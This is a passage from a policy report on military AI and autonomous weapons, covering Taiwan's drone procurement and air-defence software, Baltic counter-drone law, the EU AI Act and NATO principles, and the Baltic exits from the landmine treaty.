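Taiwan still has far fewer drones than it plans to acquire. According to 陳, the cabinet wanted 208,200 coastal attack drones, 1,416 coastal surveillance drones and 1,320 small attack boats by the end of 2031. The total of about 210,000 drones equals roughly seven weeks of Ukraine's 2024 FPV drone production, though many of Taiwan's would have to be larger and fly farther.

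The armed forces began forming drone units in 2025 and had deployed them by early 2026. The defence ministry's head of strategic planning, Huang Wen-chi, said in September that these units still lacked the surveillance drones, attack drones and boats they needed, according to 愛傳媒's *政院通過115年度追加預算 國防編1457億強化戰力 無人機、彈藥補充成重點* (2026) ("Cabinet approves supplementary budget"). The ministry planned to start buying this equipment in 2026 and to give the units basic war stocks by the end of 2027.

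The delay came from a long dispute between the government and the opposition parties that control the legislature. The cabinet proposed a special defence budget, separate from the annual budget, of NT$1.25 trillion (about US$39 billion) over eight years. Legislators capped it at NT$780 billion, according to *Taiwan expands drone defense plans as lawmakers boost funding support* (Chuang, 2026). *Taiwan revives NT$210 billion drone procurement plan amid industry hopes and concerns* (Liao, 2026) reports that legislators also removed all the funding meant for Taiwanese manufacturers and left only arms purchases. The cabinet then tried again with a bill for drones alone.

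| Measure | Money | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Special defence budget | NT$1.25 trillion proposed, NT$780 billion approved | Passed in May without the drones |
| Cabinet's special drone bill | NT$210 billion to the end of 2031 | Failed on 27 August |
| Opposition's drone law | NT$240 billion over six years, through annual budgets | Passed on 27 August |
| Supplementary defence budget | NT$145.7 billion, including NT$55.9 billion for drones and boats | Passed on 20 November |

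The opposition's law allows more money than the cabinet had requested, so the dispute was mostly about procedure and control. The law sets a guideline of NT$40 billion a year, which the government can exceed with the legislature's approval. Defence minister Wellington Koo had objected to a firm limit at that level because the ministry already planned to spend NT$42.1 billion on drones in 2027.

The supplementary budget covers about 40,000 drones and more than 100 attack boats, according to El Español's *Taiwán prepara su escudo aéreo y costero ante China* (2026) ("Taiwan prepares its air and coastal shield against China"). That is about a fifth of the drones in the cabinet's long-term plan. The legislature approved the full amount the cabinet had proposed, which suggests that the drone funding was not cut. But the approval was only two weeks old in early December, and there are no reports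 that any of these drones have reached a unit.

Some American weapons arrived sooner. In June 2024 the US government approved the sale of up to 291 Altius-600M loitering munitions, from the American company Anduril, and 720 smaller Switchblades. Anduril announced its first Altius deliveries in August 2025. A month later Taiwan's state weapons developer, the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, displayed Anduril's Barracuda-500, a low-cost cruise missile that the institute hopes to build in Taiwan.

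The institute also agreed in June 2025 to work with Auterion, an American company whose software runs on drones in Ukraine. Auterion sells both terminal guidance and software that lets drones of different makes operate as a group. The agreement could give Taiwan tools that have worked against Russian jamming. But experience with trucks and trenches is weak evidence of how well a drone would recognise a ferry in rain and high waves, so Taiwan would need its own tests at sea. Taiwanese commanders would also have to decide how much autonomy to allow, because the US directive on autonomous weapons applies only to the Pentagon.

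### T-Dome and the software that links the missiles

T-Dome is a planned air defence network that President Lai Ching-te announced in October 2025. It is meant to connect radars and interceptors so that Taiwan can shoot at aircraft, missiles and drones at several altitudes. *Enemy within?* (Chung, July 2026) reported that the budget dispute was endangering T-Dome because the Taiwanese-made Strong Bow missile could not go into the special bill. The cabinet later put Strong Bow into the supplementary budget. The military wants to spend NT$36 billion on the missile in total, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan planning to spend NT$36 billion on air defense missile system* (2026). The supplementary budget has only about NT$13 billion for seven weapon systems, so most of the money for Strong Bow has yet to come.

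Taiwan's command software is more advanced than the missile programme. On 26 November the air force put a new command system, Huanzhan, into service. 愛傳媒's *台灣防空戰力升級* (2026) ("Taiwan's air defences upgraded") describes how it combines data from a long-range warning radar, air force radar stations, early-warning aircraft and navy ships into one picture of the sky. Previously, American Patriot missiles and Taiwan's own Tien Kung missiles depended on separate radars and command systems. With Huanzhan, a missile battery can shoot at a target that a radar elsewhere has detected, and two batteries are less likely to waste missiles on the same target.

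Huanzhan also estimates how dangerous each target is and helps commanders choose an interceptor. As described, it is a decision-support system. It is unclear from the account who gives the order to fire, how long that person has to decide, or whether crews can switch to automatic fire during a mass attack. An automatic mode would be understandable, since missiles from the Chinese coast could arrive within minutes.

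An error could still be disastrous. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. The battery that hit the Tornado had classified it as an incoming missile. Combining many sensors makes such mistakes less likely, because data from a second radar can reveal the first one's error. But a wrong label in the shared picture may reach every battery. The aircraft at risk would include Taiwan's own fighters and any airliners still trying to land when an attack began.

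The armed forces plan to add more systems to the network, including American NASAMS missiles, weapons against drone swarms and possibly the American command system IBCS. They also want to connect Huanzhan with the army's and navy's command systems. Each connection changes what the software receives and recommends, so a test of Huanzhan alone does not show that the combined network will identify aircraft correctly.

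### What the public rules say about human control

Public sources on these programmes mention no defence ministry rule requiring a person to approve each strike, or requiring an AI weapon to pass a particular test or legal review. The digital ministry's AI framework and the cabinet's drone bill might have been expected to mention one. The framework refers to defence laws without naming any. The Taiwan People's Party, an opposition party, complained that the bill requested NT$210 billion in only 575 characters, according to a headline in 臺灣郵報's *因應不對稱作戰防衛需求* (2026) ("Responding to the defence needs of asymmetric warfare").

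The drone law that passed is longer, and its reported provisions deal with money, Taiwanese suppliers, certified parts and test sites for civilian and military use, but not human approval. The account of Huanzhan's entry into service describes what the system does but not any limits on its use.

This is weak evidence that no rule exists. An order about opening fire is unlikely to appear in procurement laws or reports of military ceremonies, and the armed forces could have a classified one. Taiwan also has fewer occasions to publish its position, because it has no seat at the UN talks where other governments state theirs. Even so, soldiers who know the law of war still need to know whether to launch a drone that will choose which ship to attack, and the public cannot tell what the ministry would tell them.

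Even a rule requiring approval of every strike would need to cover drones that lose their link. Taiwan might instead require a person to approve each target while a drone is within radio range, and allow drones without a link to attack only certain warships inside an area that a senior commander has closed to civilian traffic. Publishing this outline would reveal little to China, which already assumes that Taiwan will attack its landing ships. Taiwan could reasonably keep the exact area and the features that the software recognises secret, because publishing either would help China evade the drones.

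### Delays that have little to do with safety

Taiwan's drone program has moved slowly even though officials describe the threat as urgent. After the special drone bill failed, cabinet spokeswoman Lee Hui-chih said that national security could not wait and that Taiwan could no longer buy weapons the old way (魯, 2026, *立院通過無人載具條例改列年度預算*, "Legislature passes unmanned vehicle law and moves funding to the annual budget"). She was arguing for special funding and faster purchases, and there is no sign that she was asking to drop tests or legal reviews.

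The opposition's reasons for slowing the purchases were also mostly financial. Lai Shyh-bao, a legislator from the Kuomintang, the largest opposition party, argued that a huge order would quickly become obsolete. Koo replied that the government would buy the drones in yearly batches and upgrade them regularly. But an up-to-date drone that is excellent value could still mistake fishing boats for landing craft. Slower purchases or yearly batches would let engineers correct such dangerous faults before the next batch, but nothing in either man's argument would require engineers to look for them.

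The rules on Chinese parts come closer to addressing safety. The drone law bars companies and individuals from China, Hong Kong and Macau from taking part in purchases and requires certified components, with fines of up to NT$5 million (about US$157,000), according to 三立新聞網's *快訊／藍白版「無人機條例」三讀！* ("Drone law passes third reading"). A flight controller with a hidden weakness could let China disable a drone or locate its crew, so excluding suspect parts helps keep the weapon under Taiwanese control. The rule also slows production, because China dominates the world drone market and Taiwan has to develop replacements for parts such as motors and navigation chips. But certifying a chip's origin does not show how the recognition software behaves, so a drone made entirely in Taiwan can still attack the wrong ship.

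The test sites that the law requires could do more for military AI safety if the defence ministry used them to check how well drones recognise ferries, lifeboats and fishing boats in bad weather and with the link cut. If the ministry measured only range, resistance to jamming and protection against hackers, a drone could pass every test without anyone learning how often it misidentifies civilians.

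Delays of this kind also affect weapons that raise few humanitarian concerns. After Chinese drones flew over the outlying island of Kinmen in 2022, the defence ministry planned to install a counter-drone system. Saunders and Lih (2026) found in *Investigation* that it had still not delivered one four years later. The ministry now hopes to connect the armed forces' counter-drone systems by the end of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *Defense officials target 2027 for integrated counter-drone network* (2026). Safety procedures should be stricter for a drone that hunts ships by itself than for equipment that stops drones over a military base, but budget disputes and slow contracts delay both.

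They may even leave less time for safety checks. By September, manufacturers had been waiting almost ten months for the main orders, yet the ministry kept its goal of an initial drone force in 2027. The end of 2027 is 406 days after the budget vote on 20 November 2026. To have all 40,000 drones by then, the ministry would have to accept almost 100 a day, starting at once, while also signing contracts and training crews. The ministry has said it will do some preparatory paperwork early, which helps, but sea trials need finished drones. If production starts late and the deadline stays fixed, testing is one of the easiest steps to shorten.

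## Military AI in the Baltic states under EU and NATO rules

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are at peace, but drones from the war in Ukraine repeatedly flew into their airspace in 2026. Unlike Taiwan, they can test their defences against real intruders, but they must deal with them under peacetime law and above towns where nobody has taken shelter. As members of the EU and NATO, they are also covered by the EU's AI Act, which is binding but excludes defence, and by NATO's principles for military AI, which no court enforces.

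### The drone incursions of 2026

On 25 March a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia. Defence Minister Martin Herem said that by early December Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days, and six had fallen in the country (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). Most of the drones stayed for only minutes.

Ukraine told Estonia that it had not deliberately sent drones through Estonian airspace, and the wreckage has produced no evidence to the contrary. Herem listed human or technical errors in setting routes and interference from Russian air defences as possible causes. According to the news digest Via Baltica, President Zelenskyy said at a summit in Tallinn that Russia was deliberately redirecting the drones to divide Europe. Ukraine used thousands of drones against Russian targets near Estonia in that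 period, so the 39 that went astray were less than 2 per cent of the total, even if that total was only 2,000. Navigation by stored images might reduce the number that go astray, because it does not rely on satellite signals.

Two days after the Auvere strike, the three defence ministers published the *Joint statement by the Ministers of Defence of the Baltic countries* (Estonian Ministry of Defence, 2026). They asked allies to "urgently reinforce" the means of detecting and intercepting drones, and asked the EU for more long-term defence money. They also promised to prioritise air defence, counter-drone systems and acoustic sensors, but did not mention AI. The three governments had already backed the spending level cited in the statement, at least 5 per cent of GDP, in *Baltic defence ministers reiterated their commitment to increase defence spending* (Estonian Ministry of Defence, 2025),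 so it was not a response to the drones.

On 8 July 2026, during NATO's summit in Ankara, Lithuania's presidency announced that Baltic air policing would become an air defence mission, according to Lrytas' *Prezidentūra* (2026). Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026) reports that the new arrangement lets NATO move its defences more quickly and connects the jets with ground-based weapons and sensors. In mid-September, Italian jets shot down a drone, probably Russian, over central Lithuania. NATO pilots could already shoot down drones before the mission changed, however, as a Romanian aircraft did over Estonia on 19 May.

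Jets are also an unreliable defence against small drones. On the night of 10 November, Belarusian officials warned Lithuania at 22:47 that unidentified objects were approaching. About 13 minutes later, a drone crossed the border near Druskininkai. Daily Baltic's *NATO jets track drone across Lithuania but cannot shoot it down* (2026) reports that it strayed briefly into Poland, turned back and flew north across most of Lithuania. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) reports that the pilots made two failed attempts to shoot it down. Bad weather or concern about firing over the area may have been the reason. The same drone probably then crossed Latvia and entered Estonia.

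That night's reports included four drones and dozens of sightings, probably of weather balloons. Recognition software is suited to telling them apart, but a mistake could lead forces to fire a missile at a balloon or let a drone through.

Estonia also has trouble detecting low-flying drones. Herem said its radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, and that more radars and acoustic sensors would help. Estonia has weapons that can destroy drones, but keeping them ready day and night all year would take more than 1,000 people. Between late March and late November, drones came on about one day in 20, so most of those people would spend most days waiting. Automated sensors and interceptors would need far fewer people, which gives Estonia a reason to use AI even in peacetime.

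### Who may shoot down a drone in peacetime

For a time it was unclear whether the Estonian army could legally shoot at a stray military drone. Oidsalu reviewed two of the relevant laws in *Clear rules for the use of force also protect the wielder* and found no explicit right to do so in peacetime, although the law did cover threats from civilian aircraft.

Unmanned Airspace reports that on 30 April the Estonian government made the police and border guard the first to respond to civilian drones, with the army stepping in if they can't cope. For military drones the order is reversed. Parliament wrote this division of roles into law on 17 June, and all 66 members who voted supported it (Riigikogu, 2026). The law also lets the two intelligence services counter drones within their own fields. The volunteer Defence League may counter drones to protect itself and the sites it guards, and security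 firms may do so at national defence facilities (Riigikogu, 2026).

Identifying a drone correctly matters more under the law because the drone's type determines who should act first. If software labels an attack drone as a hobbyist's quadcopter, the police may lead the response and delay the army's takeover by minutes. ERR News' *Gallery* quotes Prime Minister Kristen Michal as saying that trained security teams could use shotguns or jammers under certain conditions. A guard with a shotgun chooses the target personally, but the parliament's summary of the law does not explain whether an agency may let an interceptor choose its own.

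That question is harder in Estonia than in Ukraine. A country at peace has to justify shooting under its own law and its human rights obligations, which generally tolerate much less risk to bystanders than the wartime rule of proportionality does. Most of the intruders also belong to a friendly country and are heading elsewhere. Letting one pass over an empty forest may be safer than shooting it down.

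### Estonia's AI plans and robotics companies

Estonia has the most detailed public plan of the three Baltic states. In its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Estonia* (2025), the Estonian Ministry of Defence says it wants AI to support decisions, process intelligence and speed up targeting. It promises to spend 30 to 50 per cent of the annual research budget in its ten-year defence plan on defence AI, but does not state the sum. It wants its organisations to be able to adopt AI systematically by 2030.

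The strategy is mostly evidence of what Estonia intends to do. The ministry admitted that few of its people had the relevant education and experience. Estonia's Cyber Command was still looking for ways to use AI, including in KOLT, the army's own battle-management system. The national cyber range, CR14, was developing a sandbox where companies and agencies could test AI securely.

The ministry justifies the hurry by citing Estonia's small size and the danger of invasion. It wants to copy Ukraine's use of technology against a larger enemy, and worries that Western regulation could leave Estonia with weaker AI than Russia or China. Officials are openly weighing safety rules against the threat, as the crowding-out claim predicts. But the ministry does not propose dropping any particular rule, and it accepts that Estonia must conduct a weapons review before introducing a new weapon.

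Estonia is spending larger sums on equipment. In April 2026 the government suspended a purchase of combat vehicles and moved the €500 million planned for it to air defence, drones and other unmanned systems, according to Ukrinform's *Estonia deploys first counter-drone systems on border with Russia*. C-UAS Hub's *Estonia passes new measures to counter drone and hybrid threats* adds that the country plans to expand its drone detection and defences in 2026 and 2027.

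Estonian companies already make some of the technology. Milrem builds ground robots and leads an EU-funded project, iMUGS 2, to develop a robotic vehicle for land forces. Marduk makes optical systems for finding drones, and DefSecIntel combines radars with interceptor drones from Estonia, Germany and Latvia. DefSecIntel's communications chief, Getter Oper, told ERR News that such systems could bring down stray drones without fighter jets. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, but it operates in Ukraine and has tested its products in NATO exercises.

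Much of the industry's support comes from the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research. Lawrence (2026), in *Integration of the European Capability Process in Member States' Administration*, counts Estonian participants in 53 of the 224 projects selected in the fund's first four rounds. Estonia's defence ministry expects to add at least €2 million a year of its own from 2025 to 2027.

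A binding condition bars the fund from paying for lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over choosing and attacking targets. The condition concerns strikes against people and allows defensive countermeasures, so a company could still get money for an interceptor that destroys drones by itself. Because the condition applies only to what the fund pays for, the same company could also develop a weapon without human control using private or national money.

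Companies complain more about testing. Oper said that regulations limited trials in Estonia and that the country's test ranges were overcrowded. Karmo Saar of the company Kraftworks said that mounting explosives on a drone seemed much easier in Latvia and Ukraine. In June the government presented a drone roadmap that would ease the testing rules. Easing them need not make the weapons less safe, because companies find more faults when they can get time on a range. However, relaxing the rules that keep people away from live explosives could put those people in danger.

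An Estonian parliamentary committee also wants the EU to build a drone-testing centre in a country on the EU's eastern border. The committee's chairman, Peeter Tali, argued in The Baltic Times' *Estonian Parliament makes its stance on EU drone action plan more demanding* (2026) that real drones fly there and Russia uses electronic warfare. Engineers could learn more in those conditions than on a quiet range, though Tali also hoped the centre would bring business to Estonian companies.

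### Latvia's tests and Lithuania's new drone unit

Latvia has the smallest defence budget of the three Baltic states, €2.16 billion in 2026, according to Šimonis's *Joint Defense Acquisitions* (2026). Its best-known drone project is an international coalition, led jointly with Britain since 2024, that mainly supplies drones to Ukraine. The coalition gives Latvian manufacturers customers and experience, but it is not evidence of what Latvia's own forces have in service.

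Latvia is testing Latvian-made interceptor drones on its eastern border. President Edgars Rinkēvičs and Prime Minister Andris Kulbergs said that shooting down drones with NATO jets was not a long-term solution. At the Tallinn summit, Latvia signed an agreement under which Ukraine would send experts and anti-drone systems, train specialists and help to produce drones. By the time Estonia published its defence AI strategy in 2025, Latvia had announced that it was writing one too.

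Lithuania's defence budget for 2026 is €4.79 billion, more than twice Latvia's. Its armed forces have trained over 1,000 drone operators and formed an attack unit called ANBO (Autonomous Remote Unmanned Operations). Commanders want the unit to be able to hit targets up to 200 kilometres inside enemy territory. "Autonomous" does not necessarily mean that its drones will choose their own targets, but commanders will have to decide what a drone may do if jamming cuts its link to its operator.

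On 1 June 2026, the Lithuanian and Ukrainian governments signed a letter of intent for BRAVE Lithuania, a joint grant programme for new technology. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine and Lithuania Announce the Launch of Brave Lithuania* lists AI, drones and electronic warfare among the programme's priorities. The Brave1 platform runs the Ukrainian side. LRT's *Lithuania and Ukraine join forces on defence innovation* (2026) reports that the programme will cover every stage from first concept to testing and deployment. The money is supposed to come from national budgets, the EU, donors and private investors, but neither account gives a total.

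The partnership could bring Lithuania products that have worked under Russian jamming, but also products that passed through Ukraine's short approval process without a legal review. Lithuania is not fighting an invasion, so it has time to do that review itself, as Article 36 requires.

| State | In place in 2026 | In testing or installation | Agreed or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | First drone detectors on three border sections; law on who may counter drones | Detectors for the rest of the border | Systematic use of defence AI by 2030 |
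| Latvia | Joint leadership of the drone coalition for Ukraine | Latvian-made interceptors | Ukrainian experts, systems and joint production |
| Lithuania | ANBO unit; more than 1,000 trained operators | | Strikes at up to 200 km; BRAVE Lithuania grants |

Little of the equipment in the table clearly uses AI. A drone detector may use a trained recognition model or much simpler signal processing, and most of the 1,000 Lithuanian operators presumably fly ordinary drones. Ukraine had far more AI-guided weapons in service by the same date. The Baltic governments still have time to set rules for such weapons before their soldiers depend on them.

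### When the EU's AI Act applies on the border

The AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who owns it. Targeting software that a private company builds for an army is therefore exempt. If the police then use the same software to fight crime, the Act covers that use.

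Estonia's eastern border shows how this could work. The police and border guard are installing drone detectors there and plan to cover the whole border by the end of 2026. *Estonia gets €32m EU funding for 'free world's first line of defense'* (ERR News, 2026) reports that the European Commission has given preliminary approval for nearly €32 million towards the project. The law of 17 June also provides for agencies to share their detections in a common picture of the airspace. AI could label the objects in this picture, the police and army could both see it, and the network could also include cameras.

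| Use of the network | Does the AI Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| The police look for smugglers' drones | Yes, but probably not as a high-risk use |
| The police use software to spot people crossing the border | Yes, as a high-risk use |
| The army looks for attack drones to shoot down | No |
| The security service watches for foreign agents | No, if the purpose is national security |
| During an invasion, the army uses police cameras to find enemy soldiers | No, but police use of the cameras for crime stays covered |

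The first two uses differ because the Act's high-risk list includes border-control systems that detect, recognise or identify people. Software that labels only flying objects probably falls outside that entry. If it detects people, its maker must manage risks, test its accuracy and design it so that a person can oversee it. The police must keep its logs and assign trained staff to supervise it.

A company that sells one product to both the police and the army still has to meet the EU AI Act's requirements, because the police use it. The army may then benefit from documentation and accuracy tests that the Act does not require for military systems. But those tests would measure how well the software detects people at the border, not whether it can tell soldiers from civilians.

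Governments could also try to avoid the Act by labelling ordinary policing as national security. In cases about phone and internet data, the EU's highest court has held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But it can be hard to tell the two apart at a border, because police watching a river may not know until later whether someone crossing it is a smuggler, a refugee or a saboteur.

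Estonia has argued for lighter EU rules, citing defence. The Riigikogu's EU affairs committee supported the Defence Readiness Omnibus, a package meant to speed up defence procurement and reduce paperwork. The committee's chair, Tali, said that EU law "must be adapted to the needs of the defence readiness". This position concerns defence purchases and is not evidence that Estonia wanted to delay or simplify the AI Act, whose high-risk requirements the Commission proposed postponing in a separate package in November 2025.

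Defence would be a fairly weak reason for any Baltic government to seek such a delay, because purely military systems are already exempt. On the military side, the delay would mainly help suppliers of shared systems like the border network. It would mostly affect civilian uses, such as software that screens job applicants.

The drone threat has not stopped Estonia's parliament from working on civilian safeguards for automation. At the same sitting that passed the drone law, it adopted a law on official decisions that software makes without direct human intervention. The law requires agencies to explain clearly how the procedure works, so that people know why they received a decision and how to challenge it. It also makes it easier for the state to automate such decisions, so it is not purely a safety measure.

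### NATO's six principles

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in its 2021 AI strategy. For an interceptor drone that protects a Baltic power plant, they would mean roughly the following:

- **Lawfulness:** The army may use the drone only in ways that national and international law allow.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** Identifiable people answer for its use and exercise proper judgment.
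- **Explainability and traceability:** Operators understand it well enough for their task, and reviewers can find out what happened after a mistake.
- **Reliability:** Engineers define what it is for, and test its safety and robustness throughout its life.
- **Governability:** People can detect unintended behaviour and switch the drone off.
- **Bias mitigation:** Developers look for gaps in the training data, such as too few pictures of civilian aircraft in fog.

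NATO's six principles for military AI leave difficult choices open. The reliability principle requires testing but sets no maximum number of false alarms. The governability principle does not settle whether a person must approve each interception or need only be able to cancel it. An army could therefore accept all six principles and still field a system that its neighbour considers too dangerous.

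NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board in 2022 to make its principles for responsible AI more practical, including by developing a certification standard. The alliance's revised 2024 AI strategy still listed putting the principles into practice as an aim. Most of the work falls to national armies, which buy and operate most of NATO's weapons.

The principles are not legally binding, though Estonia describes itself as committed to them. Lawfulness is a partial exception, because the treaties and customary rules it refers to bind the Baltic states anyway. Estonia also supports the US-led political declaration on military AI, which is not binding either.

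NATO allies can influence one another by refusing to connect an unreliable system to a shared network, but Estonia's strategy presents the alliance mainly as a reason to adopt AI. The ministry calls developing AI "to an extent, an obligation", because Estonian forces must be able to work with those of their allies. It leaves "AI risk thresholds" to a future unit and has not published its implementation plan, so outsiders can't tell how much unreliability it would accept.

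Estonia's policy on human control also leaves room for autonomy. The ministry considers it vital that a person make the final decision to use lethal force, but says this can happen through "kill switch solutions, presets, or other solutions". A kill switch puts the person on the loop, able to stop the weapon. Presets could go further and permit an autonomous weapon, if settings chosen before launch count as the human decision.

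Presets could be a reasonable form of control for an interceptor above the Auvere power plant if they limited its targets to small unmanned aircraft at certain heights and the area were closed to other traffic. The same wording would allow a drone to hunt vehicles on a road outside Narva that civilians also use.

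## Leaving the landmine treaty

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, but the Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, a much simpler weapon that also attacks without a further human decision. Once buried, a mine explodes when someone steps on it, whether that person is an enemy or a farmer. The convention still allows mines meant for vehicles and charges that a watching soldier sets off. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Ukraine all joined it, but Israel and Taiwan never did.

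Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how campaigners and a group of small and middle powers wrote the treaty outside the CCW, where the states that used mines most could block any ban. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it. Members had to destroy their stockpiles within four years, and 94 countries have since destroyed more than 55 million mines. But the United States, China and Russia stayed out, so the treaty has never bound the Russian army, which its Baltic members fear most.

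### How the four states acted

| State and treaty | Joined | Formal notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania, cluster munitions | 2011 | 6 September 2024 | Left on 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, mines | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia, mines | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania, mines | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Ukraine, mines | 2005 | 18 July 2025 | Declared a suspension that other members reject |

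Before leaving the landmine treaty, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Its parliament voted to do so in July 2024. Cluster munitions open in the air and scatter small bombs, some of which fail to explode and then endanger civilians much as mines do. Estonia and Latvia had never joined the treaty.

Latvia's parliament was the first to back leaving the mine treaty, in mid-April 2025, according to Counter-IED Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban*. Lithuania's parliament followed in May, and the three Baltic governments notified the UN on the same day in June. Finland and Poland left in early 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls these withdrawals the largest number from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

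Under Article 20 of the mine treaty, a withdrawal takes effect after six months. If the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. The Baltic states were at peace and could leave. The rule is meant to keep members from dropping the ban when they are most tempted to use mines, but it also gives a threatened state a reason to leave while it is still at peace. The Baltic notices don't mention this incentive.

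Ukraine could not leave this way. President Zelenskyy signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, but the government then chose to suspend its participation instead. Bereziuk reported in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention on the Prohibition of Anti-Personnel* that 299 members of parliament voted for the suspension, which is to last until Russia's armed aggression stops completely. The law came into force on 17 July, and Ukraine informed the UN the next day.

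### What the governments said they needed

The United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025) reproduces the most detailed Baltic explanation for leaving the treaty. Lithuania's government expected mines to slow an invading army, strengthen other barriers, deter Russia and wear down enemy soldiers psychologically. It also noted that Ukraine's membership had not protected it from Russian mines. According to the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025), Latvia argued that mines' contribution to its defence "cannot be replaced by alternative solutions". Latvia did not explain why drones or charges set off by soldiers could not do the same job.

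Estonia was more cautious. Its foreign ministry called withdrawal a "limited and proportionate response" in the note published in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), basing this on the "assumption" that mines could play a considerable role in restricting an invasion. None of the three governments offered evidence of how much anti-personnel mines would add to the weapons they could already use.

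Critics doubt that anti-personnel mines would add much. Humanity & Inclusion's *Ukraine announces departure from Ottawa Treaty* cites many reports that such mines no longer work in modern warfare. The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), written by two lawyers from Ukraine's defence ministry in a personal capacity, replies that this "rings hollow" to Ukrainians, who watched Russian minefields stall their own offensive. The failed offensive supports the lawyers' point about minefields in general. Anti-personnel mines make it harder for soldiers to clear a path on foot, but the offensive does not show how much difference that made, because Russian minefields also contain anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty permits, and Russian artillery and drones covered them.

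The harm to civilians is better documented. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, and the count includes casualties from explosives other than anti-personnel mines, so the figure does not predict how many civilians a fenced minefield in Lithuania would harm.

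Lithuania promised fences, warning signs, military monitoring, records of mined areas and clearance "without delay" after the fighting. These measures are realistic for a belt of mines along a border, but much harder for an army laying mines under fire as it retreats. Clearance is also slow. Croatia, whose war ended in 1995, declared its territory clear only in March 2026.

The Ukrainian lawyers accept that mines will injure Ukrainians. But they argue that Russia will mine any land it takes, without control or records, so civilians may be worse off if Ukraine fails to stop the advance. This is a serious reply to the humanitarian objection, but it holds only if anti-personnel mines help to stop the advance, which is the least certain part of the case for using them.

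### Whether Ukraine may suspend the treaty

Ukraine's one-sentence notice to the UN (United Nations, *Ukraine*, 2025) cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties but no specific article. The bill sent to parliament relied on Article 62, which sometimes lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis for the state's consent, the parties must not have foreseen the change, and the change must radically transform the obligations the state still has to perform.

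Ukraine argued that when it joined the mine treaty, it was relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. The bill's explanatory note added that Russian leaders intended to destroy Ukraine as a nation, which would make this war more than an ordinary armed conflict.

Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine’s Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) replies that the treaty's members promised "never under any circumstances" to use mines, and that Ukraine could have foreseen fighting a war. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, rejects the second point. He argues that the test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, not whether they could have.

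The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL, 2025) says that a large majority of states in the 1997 negotiations rejected a proposal to allow mines temporarily in conflicts with non-members. If so, the negotiators foresaw that a member might fight an enemy not bound by the treaty, and decided that the ban should still apply. Ukraine could answer that nobody foresaw an attack by a state that had promised to respect its borders. The negotiators did not foresee that particular enemy, but they did discuss the military disadvantage of fighting one that could still use mines.

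Human Rights Watch also relies on Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, which leaves aside questions that arise from the outbreak of hostilities between states. On this reading, Ukraine cannot use Article 62 because the change it cites is a war. But Article 73 does not itself prohibit suspension, which other rules of international law might still allow. Kolb thinks Article 62 could conceivably apply but calls its applicability "quite uncertain". He notes that no international tribunal has accepted such a claim since the Vienna Convention came into force.

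Ukraine's procedure is easier to fault. A state suspending a treaty must notify the other members and give them a chance to object, but Ukraine declared the suspension effective the day before it told the UN. Kolb concludes that Ukraine remains bound for now, though its argument under Article 62 might eventually succeed.

The other members agree that Ukraine is bound by the treaty. Austria, Belgium, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia objected, and in December 2025 a meeting of the members affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025). The Ukrainian lawyers answer that such a meeting has no power to judge violations, and they see no court where critics could bring a case. The objectors have the stronger legal argument but no obvious way to enforce the treaty.

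Ukraine was not fully complying with the treaty even before the suspension. It reported 6.4 million mines in stock in 2006 and still had almost 3.4 million in 2020, long after its deadline for destroying them. In November 2024 the United States decided to supply it with more. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (June 2026) described signs from several sources that Ukrainians were making anti-personnel mines and that the armed forces had been using them since 2024, though the scale was unclear. The suspension may therefore have been partly an attempt to legalise what the army was already doing.

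### Why Norway stayed

Norway also borders Russia, yet it kept the ban and formally objected to Ukraine's suspension. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said in April 2025 that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma against mines and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use them. On this view, Norway benefits from the treaty even though Russia ignores it, because the ban still influences other armies and armed groups.

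Geography and history probably made it easier for Norway to stay in the treaty. Its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the thinly populated Arctic, far from Oslo. The Baltic states are small, have little room to retreat and spent decades under Soviet rule. Norway also has a greater stake in the treaty, since governments concluded the negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. Its example shows that a country can border Russia and remain in the treaty, but Norway is an imperfect comparison for a country that fears losing its capital within days.

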